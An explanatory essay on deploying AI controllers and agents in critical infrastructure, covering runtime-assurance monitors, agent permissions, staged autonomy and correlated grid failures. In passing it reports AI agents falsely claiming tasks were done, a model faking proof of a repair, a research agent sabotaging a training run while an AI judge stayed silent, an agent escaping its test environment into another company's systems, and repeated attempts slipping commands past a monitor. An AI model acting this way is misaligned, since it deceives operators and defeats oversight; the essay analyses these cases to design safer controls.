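The most damaging failures may be the ones nobody notices. For instance, a frozen level sensor can keep sending its last normal reading. An AI assistant summarising the night shift then reports that the tank was stable, and no alarm sounds because the recorded value stayed within its permitted range. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an opinion piece by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, describes a related problem called "silent drift", in which a model moves outside the conditions it suits while its outputs still look plausible. Corsaro offers no data, but researchers have measured false reports of success in office-type work.

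Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 attempts by language-model agents at simulated customer-service tasks, of which 1,730 failed. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had done the job when the database showed it had not. On telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The domains differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that checking made the difference, though it is plausible. In a plant, a flow meter can provide such a check by showing whether a valve opened, as long as the agent cannot alter the meter's record.

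Using another AI to check the agent's account worked poorly. Advani tried five language models as judges, with several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A much simpler program, trained on the words in past attempts, scored 0.83.

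*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is an operator's account of the same kind of failure in a live system, a personal assistant that has run about 40 scheduled jobs since March 2026. In the failures Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into fluent, believable text and delivered it to the user. People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks reported no problem through most of the incidents. This is one person's system and it controls no machinery, so the 70% may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that a large number of tests can give false reassurance when none of them compares the final output with reality.

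### How much can a reviewer catch?

If automated checks miss errors that look plausible, a utility may ask a person to review a sample of the AI's decisions. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 small adjustments a day and gets 0.01% of them wrong, or one a day on average. An operator who reviews a random 1%, or 100 adjustments a day, will see an error about once every 100 days, while about 99 others go through unreviewed.

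If a system makes 100 adjustments a day and gets 0.01% of them wrong, an operator has a more than one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in 100 days, and might reasonably conclude that the system never fails. Even a careful reviewer would need to check about 30,000 adjustments, or 300 days' worth, without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.01%. These figures hold only if the operator recognises errors, which is doubtful when the output looks plausible.

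Random review is more likely to detect a problem when errors come in bursts. If a faulty sensor caused 500 wrong adjustments in an afternoon, a 1% sample would include about five of them. Sampling is still worth doing because drift and sensor faults often produce runs of similar errors. It is least likely to catch an isolated mistake, which may be enough to cause serious harm if it involves a chlorine dose or a major switch.

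### The operator who has to take over

Utilities often respond to these problems by keeping a person in the control room. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this may fail. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations nobody foresaw. The operator must therefore handle the hardest cases with little recent practice.

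Bainbridge identified several reasons why operators struggle to take over from an automated system. People lose skills they don't use. They also find it very hard to watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the up-to-date picture of the plant that comes from running it by hand. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of an automated plant may still have skills from their years of manual work, but their successors will not. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

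Later studies support parts of this argument, although most were done outside control rooms. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds for plant operators, they may remember how to close a valve but be slow to work out which one to close.

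Medicine provides more recent evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

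People also accept bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Corsaro describes how infrastructure operators could grow so used to a tool's recommendations that the tool in effect makes the decisions. The system would still officially be advisory, even if no operator had rejected its advice for months.

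### Would a person have done better?

The case for autonomy is that people make mistakes too. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and lead to more misjudgements, and that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient alone in a crisis. A tired operator facing hundreds of alarms at night may well do worse than an automated controller. A system that makes one mistake in 10,000 adjustments could be a clear improvement.

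The simulator studies cannot show how AI compares with human operators. Alhazmi compared the models with conventional controls and fixed rules, but not with people. Vyas and Mercangöz compared their agents with a plant in which nobody responded to the fault, but a real crew would be very unlikely to do nothing for three hours while the pressure readings made no sense.

A fair test would give qualified operators and the AI the same simulated plant, scenarios, information and powers, and run in real time. Some sessions should take place at night. People who did not build the AI should choose the scenarios, including false alarms and quiet periods as well as emergencies. The researchers should record needless interventions, breaches of safe operating limits and lost output as well as trips. They should also test operators who have to take over a problem after hours of watching the AI, because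 that is how many autonomous plants would work in practice.

Even this test is difficult because failures are rare. If operators mishandle one upset in 100 and the AI mishandles one in 200, a study would need more than 4,000 upsets on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An AI can work through that many in a simulator, but a utility could not spare its operators long enough to do the same. Researchers would have to use fewer, harder scenarios, and then check the AI's routine decisions by running it alongside the operators of a real plant without letting it control anything.

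## How can an autonomous controller be kept within safe limits?

Testing cannot show that a learned controller will never make a dangerous mistake, because serious failures are too rare for tests to count. Engineers can also limit the damage from a mistake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such limits alongside testing, since nobody can yet fully verify a realistic learned system. The limits on a controller that runs equipment apply to physical quantities such as levels and pressures, while those on an agent that works through software apply to what it may access and what evidence it needs before it acts.

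### Putting a simple controller behind the AI

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands while the plant is running and overriding any that are unsafe. Control engineers developed a common version, the simplex design, in the 1990s. The AI proposes a command, and a simple, verified monitor predicts its effect on the plant. The monitor passes the command on if the plant would remain recoverable. Otherwise, a fallback takes over, such as a basic controller that closes a valve.

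Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit, while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

In words, the AI's command may go through only if the fallback could still keep the plant within its safe operating limits afterwards. To write this as a formula, let S be the safe operating limits, x the plant's present condition, and F(t, x) its condition after the fallback has run for a time t. The set of recoverable conditions is

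R = { x : F(t, x) is in S for every t ≥ 0 }

Let N(x, a) be the plant's predicted condition at the next check if it carries out the AI's command a. The monitor then follows a rule that *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives in a similar form:

command sent = a if N(x, a) is in R, and the fallback's command otherwise

A plant that starts in a recoverable condition then stays safe. Each command that passes the check leaves the plant recoverable at the next one, and if a command fails, the fallback starts from a condition it can handle. The checks must be frequent enough that nothing goes wrong between them. Engineers can't simulate the fallback for ever, so they usually stop once the simulated plant reaches a resting state they know is safe.

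The set R depends on the plant and the fallback but not on the AI, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety analysis. This is a large advantage when developers release new models every few months.

The design works the same way when a person is in charge. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its ground-avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had suggested that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Plant operators might also switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

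### A tank that must stay below 8 metres

Suppose an AI controls the flow into a tank whose level must stay below 8 m. The level is rising by 0.6 m an hour, and the fallback, which closes a large, slow inlet valve, needs 30 minutes to stop the rise. The water could rise another 0.3 m in that time, so control must pass to the fallback at 7.7 m:

switching level = limit − rate of rise × (fallback time + sensor delay)

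8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 7.7 m

If the sensor reports ten minutes late, the water is already 0.1 m higher than the reading, so the fallback must take over at a reading of 7.6 m. The calculation assumes that the water keeps rising at full speed until the valve has closed. In practice the rise would slow as the valve closed, which leaves a small margin below 8 m.

The AI's next command can also change how fast the level rises. If the AI could open a second inlet and double the rise to 1.2 m an hour, the fallback would have to take over at 7.4 m. The monitor could therefore allow the second inlet only below that level, and let the AI keep using the first inlet up to 7.7 m.

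Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the AI. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell to 7.69 m, the AI might open the valve again at once, and the repeated switching would wear the valve out. The monitor could instead wait until the level fell to 7.2 m, or until an operator had found the cause. The Great Lakes states' ban on automatic restarts at unattended water plants has a similar effect.

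Some newer designs change the AI's command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe, instead of replacing the command. This can make control smoother but takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours the simplex design where hardware is limited and decisions are urgent.

### Where the protection fails

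If the level sensor gets stuck reading 7.2 m, the monitor never takes over and the tank overflows. A separate float switch wired directly to the valve is a cheap precaution. The F-16's system checks that incoming data are plausible, and it doesn't act if a supporting subsystem has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

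Some uncertainty remains even when every sensor works. In the simulated acetone plant, a biased pressure sensor and a blocked vent looked alike at first. Suppose a command is safe in one condition and dangerous in another that gives similar readings. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that no monitor can reliably permit the command in the safe condition and block it in the dangerous one. Their result has the form

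α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of permitting the command when it is dangerous, and β is the chance of blocking it when it is safe. The third term, δ, measures how different the readings are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they always reveal the condition. With identical readings, a monitor that lets the dangerous command through only 1% of the time must block the safe one at least 99% of the time. The plant can still run safely if the monitor permits only commands that are safe in both conditions, and hands control to the fallback when there are none.

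Wan and colleagues also show how repeated attempts can get a dangerous command past a monitor. If the monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly passing any dangerous command and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k different dangerous commands gets through is 1 − 0.95^k, or 40% for ten commands and 92% for fifty. An AI may make repeated attempts without trying to cause harm. *From Detection to Action* (2026), for example, describes a process-control system in which language-model agents get a new prompt and try again when a plan fails validation. Wan and colleagues recommend using a fixed calculation to work out the full set of permitted commands in advance, so that repeated attempts don't make a dangerous command more likely to get through.

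The monitor's prediction also depends on its model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model. For example, a storm might double the inflow to the tank, or the valve might stick half open. Engineers can allow for a range of inflows, but the fallback must then take over earlier. Sometimes a simulation produces no result, as in 19 of the 20 line tests on the simulated grid in the previous section. A conservative monitor should refuse the command when this happens.

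Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so its last resort may be to disconnect customers. A tank, by contrast, is safe once its inlet closes, and an aircraft can circle even though it cannot stop in the air.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a learned controller on a small simulated grid that had lost a line. The controller lasted an average of 50 steps out of 200 on its own, and 158 with a safety check that simulated each action one step ahead. But with the check, the most heavily loaded line still reached an average peak of 114% of its limit. According to the paper's appendix, the check replaced rejected actions with no action, which does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. A redesigned controller that chose among broader actions,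 with the same kind of check, lasted all 200 steps and peaked at 85%. On a larger grid, the unprotected controller also lasted all 200 steps, so the experiment gives only limited support for the check.

A fallback may also fail together with the AI it is meant to replace. If both controllers reach the tank's valve through the same network switch, a fault in that switch disables both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore calls for a safety analysis that covers shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communications and timing. A local controller with its own sensor and battery is a much better fallback than a second program on the same server.

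### Limiting agents that act through software

Engineers can calculate how fast a tank fills, but they have no comparable formula for telling whether a change to a server's settings is a mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a way to check agents' changes to cloud systems, but it can offer only probabilistic assurance that a change is sound. Keeping software agents within safe limits therefore depends more on restricting what they can do.

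Fixed checks still help when an agent's commands move physical equipment. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for a synchrotron, a large X-ray source used in research. Before any motor moves, the server runs five checks, including ones on speed and distance. These run outside the language model, so a badly worded prompt cannot switch them off. The researchers tested the checks with four language models, but only on a simulated motor controller.

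*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Microsoft, describes a system in daily use at a large cloud provider. It controls more than 20 AI agents that help manage network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Each request must pass five layers of permission, covering the platform, the tool, the function, the values the agent enters and the circumstances. For example, an agent might be allowed to look up device details but not change them, and only for up to ten devices during an active incident. An agent also cannot exceed the rights of the person it acts for.

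The agents can read from network devices but cannot write to them. When an agent finds a likely fix, it passes the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and tested. As in the simplex design, the unpredictable component proposes an action and a simpler one carries it out.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It refused 0.3% of legitimate requests. These results are encouraging evidence that the restrictions held, but they don't show that the agents could safely have had permission to change devices. Malik and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler system and no deliberate attack by outside testers. The amount of use is also unclear, because the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks, while the results list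 450 a day by agents. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of one agent passing bad output to another.

Permissions settle whether an agent may take a kind of action, but not whether the action is right at that moment. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes requiring independent proof before an irreversible step. Suppose an agent at a waterworks wants to change the chlorine dose:

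1. The agent declares the change to a control hub, which issues a unique number and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent asks the laboratory system for a recent water test, the flow meter for the current flow and the staff system for confirmation that a qualified operator is on duty.
3. Each source signs its answer with its own secret key. The signature also covers the unique number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the answer or reuse it for another change.
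4. The hub checks the signatures and applies fixed rules. It refuses the change if anything is missing, out of date or outside the rules.
5. The hub records the evidence and its decision in a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of earlier entries, so altering an old entry breaks the chain.

The agent cannot sign the evidence itself, so it could not fake proof of a repair as GPT-5-mini did in the smart-home experiment.

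Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept and worked through two examples, a software release and a medical prescription. The paper gives no measurements of speed, error rates or resistance to attack. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature shows who supplied a fact but not whether the fact is true. Conditions can change between the check and the action, and an agent might divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. Collecting the evidence also takes time, which is acceptable for changing a chlorine dose but not for disconnecting a faulty power line.

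Someone still has to review whether the permissions and rules make sense. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve or audit it. A second AI may not be an independent reviewer. In a simulation DeBardeleben cites, an Anthropic research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge didn't report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. An approver needs different information or a different task from the proposer, and a person should probably approve the most serious actions.

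Software limits can also have flaws. DeBardeleben describes how, in July 2026, an agent under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case was unusual because OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking and had reduced its tendency to refuse. Still, it supports keeping a way to stop an agent without relying on the software that contains it.

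### Introducing autonomy in stages

A utility can start by running the AI alongside its operators without letting it control anything, often called shadow mode. The AI receives live readings and records what it would do, while staff run the plant as usual. Staff can then look for unsafe proposals, needless interventions and long delays. For a pumping system, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the AI may do | What it must show before moving on |
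|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record proposed pump settings | No unexplained unsafe proposals through a full range of seasons |
| Advice | Show proposals to operators | Operators reject bad advice, including deliberate errors in drills |
| Limited authority | Adjust one pump within a narrow range while staff are on site | Few takeovers by the fallback, and a cause found for each |
| Wider authority | Schedule several pumps, with the chlorine dose still needing approval | Continued review, with a return to an earlier stage after serious faults |

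Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the AI had been in charge. The AI's proposal to lower the tank level may look harmless because the operator kept the tank full. A simulator can show how the AI's choices would add up over time, but only as accurately as its model of the plant allows. The utility therefore needs more staff than usual when it first gives the AI limited authority, even though it may have bought the AI to save labour.

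The utility should set the conditions for each stage before it sees the results, because managers may otherwise find reasons to continue a project that has already cost a lot. It should also return the AI to shadow mode after a major model update. Runtime assurance may keep the new model within physical limits, but it doesn't ensure that the model will run the pumps well.

Operators should not automatically give an AI controller more authority because it has performed well. In the cloud system that Malik and colleagues describe, agents can never start the approval process for the riskiest changes, however well they have performed. By contrast, Google moved its AI from giving advice on data-centre cooling to controlling it directly. The difference is sensible if it reflects the harm a mistake could do. Even years of good pump schedules provide little evidence of how an AI would perform in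 rare emergencies, so a water utility could widen the AI's routine authority while still requiring approval for actions that might contaminate the water.

### Practising manual operation

Many fallbacks eventually depend on people, who need regular practice to take over safely. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises.

Drills should test diagnosis as well as valve operation, because the airline pilots in the earlier study had more trouble with mental tasks than with the controls. An instructor could freeze one sensor in a simulator, let the AI act on its reading, and then hand control to the operators without explaining the fault. Operators also need occasional shifts running the real plant by hand in safe conditions, since a simulator may leave out problems such as sticking valves and missing keys.

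Drills also measure how long the fallback takes, which the safety calculation needs. Suppose the tank's fallback is an operator who must notice an alarm, reach the valve and close it by hand. The utility assumes this takes 30 minutes, but in a night drill it takes 50. If the level rises 0.6 m an hour, control must pass to the operator at 7.5 m instead of 7.7 m. Without the drill, the utility might use a switching level that gives the operator too little time.

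The automatic fallback also needs testing, because a valve that has stayed open for a year may not close when the monitor sends the command. Staff can test it during planned maintenance, with enough stored water to cover a failure. Manual shifts and tests cost money and may use more energy than the AI's schedule would, so the savings that vendors promise from autonomy should account for these costs.

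### How tight should the limits be?

In their March 2026 paper, Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy", which means matching the AI's freedom to the task and keeping people responsible for the rest. They expect crises to keep producing surprises however good the technology becomes. People make mistakes in a crisis too, but they can reinterpret an unfamiliar problem and judge which services matter most.

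The paper therefore assigns different kinds of oversight to different tasks. Full automation suits tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, if there are safeguards and a fallback. For routine operation and predictive maintenance, the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene. When the AI restores service after a failure, a person must first approve each high-consequence action. In a large crisis, people set the goals, limits and priorities, and the AI works within them.

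This is a reasonable division of labour, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue for it without testing it in an experiment. They also don't explain how a system would recognise that routine operation had become a crisis. An AI that misinterprets an unfamiliar event may not alert anyone that it needs more supervision. Simple triggers could help, such as handing over control whenever two independent sensors disagree or the fallback has taken over twice in an hour. Operators should also be able to declare a crisis without the software having to confirm it.

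The main objection to tight limits is that they give up some of the benefit of autonomy. If approval adds five minutes to restoring power to 20,000 homes, those homes lose a combined 100,000 minutes of supply. Physical limits also reduce the capacity the AI can use. Suppose the tank's engineers allow for a rise of 1.2 m an hour, an hour for the fallback to work and a half-hour sensor delay. The fallback must then take over at 6.2 m, leaving almost a quarter of the tank's height unavailable to the AI. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that hard limits can become too restrictive or even impossible to satisfy.

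*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss is avoidable. The paper studies a filter that blocks an action only if it would make the system unrecoverable, and proves that an AI trained with this filter can eventually perform as well as the best controller that always stays safe. In simulated robot tasks, the filtered AI broke no safety limits during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered versions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar benefit for software agents, where simple checks improved both safety and the share of tasks completed.

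The proof assumes a perfect filter, which would require knowing exactly which conditions are recoverable. A utility might know this almost exactly for one tank, but not for a national grid. Much of the performance lost to tight limits therefore comes from uncertainty about the plant, and better measurements can regain some of it. For example, removing the tank sensor's ten-minute delay would widen the AI's operating range by 0.1 m. Human approval is harder to speed up, so utilities should reserve it for actions whose consequences justify the wait.

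Some plants don't need an autonomous AI. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. The chemical plant in Alhazmi's tests is probably such a plant, since conventional controls did better there than the language models.

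## How can sound systems fail together?

A monitor and a fallback protect one plant at a time, and the engineers who design them usually assume that the rest of the network will behave normally. Many plants can each pass a check based on that assumption and still collapse together, because the check does not cover what happens when other plants fail or act at the same moment.

### How failures spread

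In a cascade, each part that fails puts more strain on those that remain. Suppose three power lines can each safely carry 100 MW and share a load of 210 MW equally. Each carries 70 MW, so each would pass inspection on its own. If one line fails, the other two must carry 105 MW each, and both soon disconnect. Grid operators guard against this by planning for the loss of any single large component, which here would mean limiting the total load to 200 MW. That limit still gives no protection if two lines fail at once.

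In a common-cause failure, parts fail together because they share a component, a model, a supplier or an assumption, without one failure having to trigger the next. Suppose a pump has two controllers, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from a network switch they share, both fail together about once in 10,000 days, or a hundred times as often. Adding a third controller on the same switch would hardly reduce that rate.

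Many controllers can also respond the same way to one signal when nothing has broken. If thousands of home batteries are set to charge whenever the price of electricity falls below 10 cents, they may all start in the same second. Each battery stays within its limits, but demand on the local grid jumps. Large power stations have a similar problem because market schedules change on the hour. In its analysis of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, EPRI notes that these changes have contributed to past oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid.

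### How 10,000 batteries can behave like ten

Suppose a company manages 10,000 home batteries. At any moment, each one charges or discharges a little more or less than the company forecast, with a standard deviation σ of 2 kW. The correlation ρ measures how far the batteries depart from the forecast together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they move in step. For N batteries, the standard deviation of the total is

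spread of the total = σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

The formula comes from adding variances, which are squared standard deviations. Each battery contributes σ², and each pair of batteries contributes another 2ρσ². Because 10,000 batteries form nearly 50 million pairs, even a weak correlation can add more to the total variance than the batteries' individual variances do.

| Correlation ρ | Spread of the total | Number of independent batteries with an equally variable average |
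|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 MW | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 MW | 99 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 MW | 10 |
| 1 | 20 MW | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the errors of 10,000 batteries cancel out no better than those of ten independent batteries. Adding another 10,000 would double the spread of the total error and barely reduce the variability of the average error.

Home batteries owned by 10,000 different families are not independent if they all run the same model or respond to the same price. The company could easily miss this, because on an ordinary day, when families cook and charge their cars at different times, it might measure a low correlation. The correlation could jump close to 1 when the price spikes or a faulty software update arrives. A standard deviation also describes ordinary variation rather than the worst case. If each battery can switch from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW, the fleet can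 shift the balance of the grid by 100 MW within seconds.

Acting together can be useful, as when a power station fails and the grid operator wants every battery to discharge at once. Engineers make this safe by tying each battery's output to the grid's frequency, which falls when power is short, so that the batteries ease off as the grid recovers. Batteries that follow a price updated every five minutes get no such correction until the next update, and by then they may have overshot.

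### Programs that sold to one another

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems reinforcing one another in financial markets. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The account from the joint investigation by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, begins with one large investor's order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program carrying out the order was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

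High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's safety system then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after.

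The selling program followed a fixed rule, and regulators did not blame learned AI. A test of that program alone, in a market with normal volume, would probably have found nothing wrong, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. Prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market that day, and economists still disagree about how much each factor contributed. A power grid could not pause as the exchange did, because it has to balance supply and demand continuously.

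### Data centres that left the grid together

The first large loss of data-centre demand in Virginia began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes how equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to reconnect it, as designed. Because the attempts were staggered, the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each fault correctly in less than a tenth of a second.

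Each fault made the voltage dip. When this happens, data centres' backup systems switch the computers to batteries, and normally switch them back once the voltage recovers. Some data centres also count the dips. A typical setting moves the whole site to backup power after three dips in a minute, and the site stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

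The setting is sensible for a single data centre, because three dips in a minute suggest that more trouble is coming. The backup systems kept the computers running, as intended. But many sites had similar settings and received the same signal. Grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power stations rather than large customers. Generation then exceeded the remaining demand, so frequency and voltage rose. Neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC attributes the event to ordinary protection settings and does not mention AI control.

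A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of the load on PJM's system. PJM cut generation quickly and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. Cascades begin when the response to one disturbance creates another, as the first group's response did here. In 2024 the data centres had mostly responded alike to a single disturbance.

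Rules have followed slowly. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, sets out seven actions for grid companies. These include modelling a data centre's computers separately from its cooling, studying what happens if many sites stop drawing power at the same time, installing recorders that capture how each site behaves during a fault, and setting up direct lines of communication with data centres. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions.

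Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves and can enforce NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for "computational loads", meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for these standards and 1 March 2027 for a plan for further ones. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

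The first standards will leave out the most relevant requirement, "ride-through", which would oblige data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. PJM expects rules on this only in 2027. The standards may also miss groups of smaller sites. In *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, Walton (2026) reports that the October draft covered sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Ten 40 MW sites with identical settings would each fall below that threshold, although together they could disconnect 400 MW of demand.

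### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal and was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to many interacting factors, and the panel's published findings do not list an AI system among those factors.

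The problem was high voltage. Part of the power on an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage, while some generators and devices called shunt reactors absorb it, which lowers the voltage. When one of these generators disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the danger to its neighbours grows.

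According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 MW of generation around Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, followed within about a second by 928 MW spread over five provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal began to disconnect customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But this does not lower high voltage, and can raise it further by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

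Some of the earlier decisions had been reasonable by themselves. Operators had damped oscillations that day with measures agreed between Spain and France, but these also raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff, who switched the reactors by hand, could not connect the rest in time. An automatic switch with a fixed rule might have done so, which makes the blackout partly an argument for automation.

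Some parts were unsound, however. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than they should have, and many wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage at all. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) also reports the panel's warning about solar plants that cut their output quickly when prices turn negative. Each owner's decision makes commercial sense, but the combined drop in output can strain the grid. The panel also learned from manufacturers that many small solar inverters had disconnected because of high voltage, but it could not investigate them in depth.

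### A queue of driverless cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic signals went dark, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo's AI-driven taxis stopped in the road, in some cases in front of emergency crews and buses.

Waymo's cars are programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, in a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the confirmation requests spiked, and the backlog left cars waiting.

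Such a queue can grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises incoming requests to 100 a minute, 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last must wait another 15 minutes for an answer. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this, because help would arrive within seconds.

Waymo has not said how many cars stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told California's regulator of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety,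 told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

Koopman's distinction is useful, but the software contributed to the problem by sending every car's uncertain decisions to the same small group of people. Stanford CIS also describes robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo promises an update that tells the whole fleet about regional power cuts, so that cars cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a false report of a power cut could make every car less cautious at once, so Waymo would need to test how the fleet responds to false reports as well as accurate ones.

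### When AI and electricity depend on each other

The San Francisco cars had enough charge to keep driving, but they stopped because the city's traffic signals had lost power and the remote staff could not keep up. As utilities move forecasting, outage reviews and battery control onto AI services, a power cut could disable some of the tools that operators use to restore power.

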